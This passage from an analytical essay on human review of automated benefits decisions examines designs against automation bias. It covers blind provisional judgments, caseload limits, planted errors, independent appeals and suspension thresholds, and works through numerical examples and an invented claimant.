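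Recording both answers also shows how much the output influences the official. Suppose her provisional result differs from the output in 120 of 1,000 files, and she switches to the output in 90 of these. The output has changed 9% of her decisions and raised her agreement rate from 88% to 97%, but an ordinary log would record only the 97%. If a later audit finds that the output was right in 60 of the 90 files, switching corrected 60 decisions and introduced 30 errors.

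The main drawback is the extra time. If the first judgment takes 15 minutes and the official would otherwise have accepted the output in two, the agency loses most of the time it hoped to save. The agency could instead hide the output in a random tenth of files and still measure its influence, but this would protect few claimants from a hasty decision. The agency also cannot hide the output when the software has selected the case for investigation, because the official knows from the start that something looked suspicious.

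### Equal effort to accept and to reject

When rejecting an output takes more work than accepting it, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool, a busy official may reject only the outputs with the most serious errors. To avoid this, an agency can require a short, case-specific reason for either choice, leave the answer box blank until the official fills it in, and apply the same rule on supervisor approval to both choices.

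The official in the earlier example, who had 90 minutes for 60 recommendations, could reject at most six. If accepting and rejecting each took a minute and a half, she could reject as many as she thought necessary. The agency would learn less about each rejection but more about each acceptance.

Making overrides take more effort can also help by deterring careless ones. In an earlier example, a reviewer reversed 60% of 100 wrong refusals and 10% of 900 right ones, removing 60 errors and adding 90. If having to write a reason lowers these rates to 40% and 2%, she removes 40 errors and adds 18. If it instead halves both rates, she removes 30 and adds 45.

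It is unclear which of these happens in a real office. Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Allegheny County's staff rejected some wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so extra steps do not prevent every correction. An agency could test this by randomly assigning officials to a form that requires reasons only for rejections or to one that requires them for both acceptances and rejections, and then re-examining a sample of their decisions.

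### Caseload limits

A limit on caseload is the most direct remedy for lack of time. An agency first measures how long a proper review takes, then assigns each official no more files than fit into the day. For the official described earlier, who needed 25 minutes for each file, the limit is 16 files a day. An office that receives 400 files a day would need 25 officials under this limit, compared with ten if each handled 40 files.

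The agency must also decide what happens to files above the limit. If the system's refusals take effect automatically after a week, some claimants will still be refused without an official reading their files. If claimants receive provisional payments until someone reads their files, the delay costs the agency money, which gives it a reason to hire staff. But some claimants will receive money they are not entitled to, and the agency may fail to recover it.

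The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and notes that the amount depends on the task. Someone can check quickly whether a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver committed an offence. The EDPS cites work on aviation, where time pressure makes automation bias worse. Experiments by Rastogi and colleagues also found that people with more time kept fewer wrong predictions.

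These findings make a caseload limit plausible, but none of them comes from a public office that lowered its officials' caseloads. Lipsky would expect new demand to absorb the extra staff. An agency with several offices could test a limit by randomly assigning officials 16, 25 or 40 files a day for three months and having other officials re-examine a sample without seeing the system's output. If officials made no more errors with 25 files than with 16, the office in the example would need 16 officials instead of 25.

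### Planted errors and audits of overrides

An agency can plant errors to see how many its officials catch, since ordinary logs do not record which outputs were wrong. Baggage screening already uses this method. According to the EDPS, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. This keeps her alert even though real threats are rare.

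A benefits office could measure how often officials catch wrong outputs by planting invented claimants whose outputs are known to be wrong. If officials caught 24 of 40 planted errors, the office could estimate that they catch about 60%, with a plausible range of roughly 45% to 74%. If 5% of real outputs are wrong, the office would have to re-examine about 800 real files to find 40 errors.

The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. An agency that plants obvious mistakes, such as a missing digit in someone's income, will overestimate how well its staff detect subtle ones. Officials may also learn to recognise the fictional claimants. The agency must use fictional claimants, or intercept every altered file, so that no real claimant is harmed by a deliberate error. It should also warn staff that tests will occur, because officials who discover a secret test may stop trusting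 their managers.

Planting errors in a system's outputs does not show how often officials wrongly override correct ones. To measure that, the agency needs someone to re-examine a random sample of real decisions, both acceptances and overrides, without seeing the system's output or the original decision. Auditing only the overrides, as the American inspector general did with releases from immigration detention, would encourage officials to agree with the system.

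The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after the harm has occurred, and that people outside the sample benefit only if the agency uses the findings to correct the system. The EDPS recommends larger samples where risk is high or the system's output is uncertain, and samples diverse enough to reveal errors that affect particular groups.

Of these designs, planted errors have the closest parallel in real public work. The fault in Allegheny County was in effect an accidental test of this kind. Baggage screening shows that organisations can run such tests routinely, though the EDPS gives no figures on how much they improve detection. The EDPS also cites a study of process control in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Neither setting is much like a benefits office, since a weapon in a bag is easier to define than a wrongful refusal of benefits.

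### Appeal to someone who has not relied on the output

An appeal can bring in facts that nobody entered into the system. It is less useful if the appeal officer starts with the system's output and the first official's conclusion. Under a stricter design, the officer reaches a provisional view from the evidence and the claimant's account, and only then sees the output and the earlier decision. Under the European guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, so an agency may have to show the officer the output at some stage.

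This resembles what the EDPS calls a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess a case without knowing each other's view. In the sequential version, the second person checks the first one's decision, which takes less work but makes it easier to repeat a mistake.

Suppose the first official leaves 40 wrong refusals in place. Suppose also that an independent appeal officer catches 60% of those that reach her, while an officer who starts from the earlier decision catches only 20%.

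| Share of these people who appeal | Wrong refusals left by an independent officer | Wrong refusals left by an officer who starts from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 32 |
| Half | 28 | 36 |

With independence, 16 people avoid a wrong refusal if everyone appeals, but only eight do if half appeal. Green objects that a right to human intervention burdens people already harmed by a decision, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. An agency can reduce this problem by stating the decisive facts in the refusal letter and accepting appeals by telephone. It can also send a random sample of refusals to the appeal officer without waiting for a request, which would reach some of the people Huq expects not to appeal.

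A second full examination costs about as much as the first and delays the final decision. The studies of judges, hotline staff and caseworkers did not test this kind of appeal. Internal reviews in Australian aged care changed many decisions, but that does not show that reviewers do better when they have not seen the output.

### Suspension when review fails

Audits do not protect people if managers ignore the results. Robodebt continued for more than two years after a Senate committee severely criticised it. An agency can instead set a minimum standard for its officials' performance in advance. If they fall below it, the agency stops using the system's output and gives pending cases to staff who decide without it.

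The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose an agency plants 40 errors a month and suspends the tool if officials catch fewer than 20 in each of two consecutive months. If officials' true detection rate is 60%, they will fall below 20 about 7% of the time in a single month, but only about 0.5% of the time in two consecutive months. If their true rate is 40%, the rule will suspend the tool about three-quarters of the time. Suspending the tool after a single bad month would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

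Under Article 26, organisations must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Each organisation judges for itself when it has such a reason. A numerical limit would make the duty harder to evade, especially if someone outside the organisation receives the results. The EDPS summarises proposals by the researcher Johann Laux that rest on distrust of overseers as well as of systems. They include rotating overseers, publishing tests of how well oversight works, and letting courts review oversight.

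Suspending an automated system is disruptive if the agency has dismissed the people who used to do the work, or if the remaining staff have lost the skill. A benefits office without enough trained staff may leave every claimant waiting, including those whose claims the system would have correctly approved. To avoid this, the agency has to pay for extra trained staff it hopes not to need. It could reduce the delays by suspending only the system's recommendations to refuse claims.

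There appears to be no study of officials working under an automatic rule of this kind. Poland stopped profiling unemployed people in 2019 after about five years, but governments that abandon a system have usually done so after political or legal pressure. Such cases therefore provide little evidence of how well a limit set in advance would work.

### One refusal from score to appeal

Ruth, an invented claimant, has two part-time cleaning jobs and applies for help with her rent. She earns £600 a month from one and £700 from the other, and the income limit is £1,500. Her second employer paid February's wages late, so the tax records for March show £2,000.

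The agency's model predicts whether a full check would find a claimant ineligible. It gives Ruth a score of 0.71, and the software recommends refusal above 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 implies, by the formula used for bail, that a wrongful refusal is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Green's proposal would have required the agency to defend that choice in public before using the system.

An official in a hurried office has five minutes for Ruth's case. Her screen shows "refuse: income above limit", and the tax record confirms the figure. She can accept the recommendation with one click, but she must write a paragraph to reject it. Ruth receives a letter saying that her income is too high. If she appeals, another official sees the same recommendation and the same £2,000 figure.

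In an office that uses all seven designs, a named official, Ms Cole, has legal power to grant the claim and 25 minutes to examine it. She does not see the score at first. She might notice that one employer's payment is twice the usual amount and call the firm. If she misses it and enters a provisional refusal, the output then matches her decision, because both rely on the same misleading record. She gives a reason, as she would have to for a grant, and signs the refusal.

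The letter names Ms Cole and states that Ruth's March income of £2,000 exceeded the £1,500 limit. Ruth can see that the figure includes two months' wages from one job. She appeals by telephone and sends a bank statement. The appeal officer, who has seen neither the score nor Ms Cole's conclusion, works out that Ruth earns £1,300 a month and grants the claim from the original date.

The agency records the cause as late wages and searches for other refusals with a double payment. It also adds this mistake to its planted errors. If officials keep missing it, the agency suspends recommendations to refuse people with irregular wages until someone corrects the model. Without Ruth's appeal, the agency would have found the mistake in her case only if the case had been in the audit sample.

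The designs will not work as well in every case as in Ruth's. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong and most have higher scores than hers. First reviewers in the hurried office reverse 20% of the wrong refusals and 1% of the right ones, compared with 60% and 5% in the redesigned office. In both offices, half the people still wrongly refused after this review file an appeal, as do a tenth of those rightly refused. Appeal officers in the hurried office reverse 30% of the wrong refusals they see and 2% of the right ones, compared with 60% and 5% in the redesigned office.

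| | Hurried office | Redesigned office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected at first review | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals corrected on appeal | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 68 | 28 |
| Wrong grants created | 11 | 49 |
| Total errors | 79 | 77 |

With these invented rates, the redesigned office makes almost as many errors in total, but it wrongly refuses 40 fewer people and wrongly pays 38 more. If a wrongful refusal is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment, the harm falls from 113 units to 91. First review takes about 417 hours instead of 83, or roughly eight extra hours for each wrongful refusal avoided.
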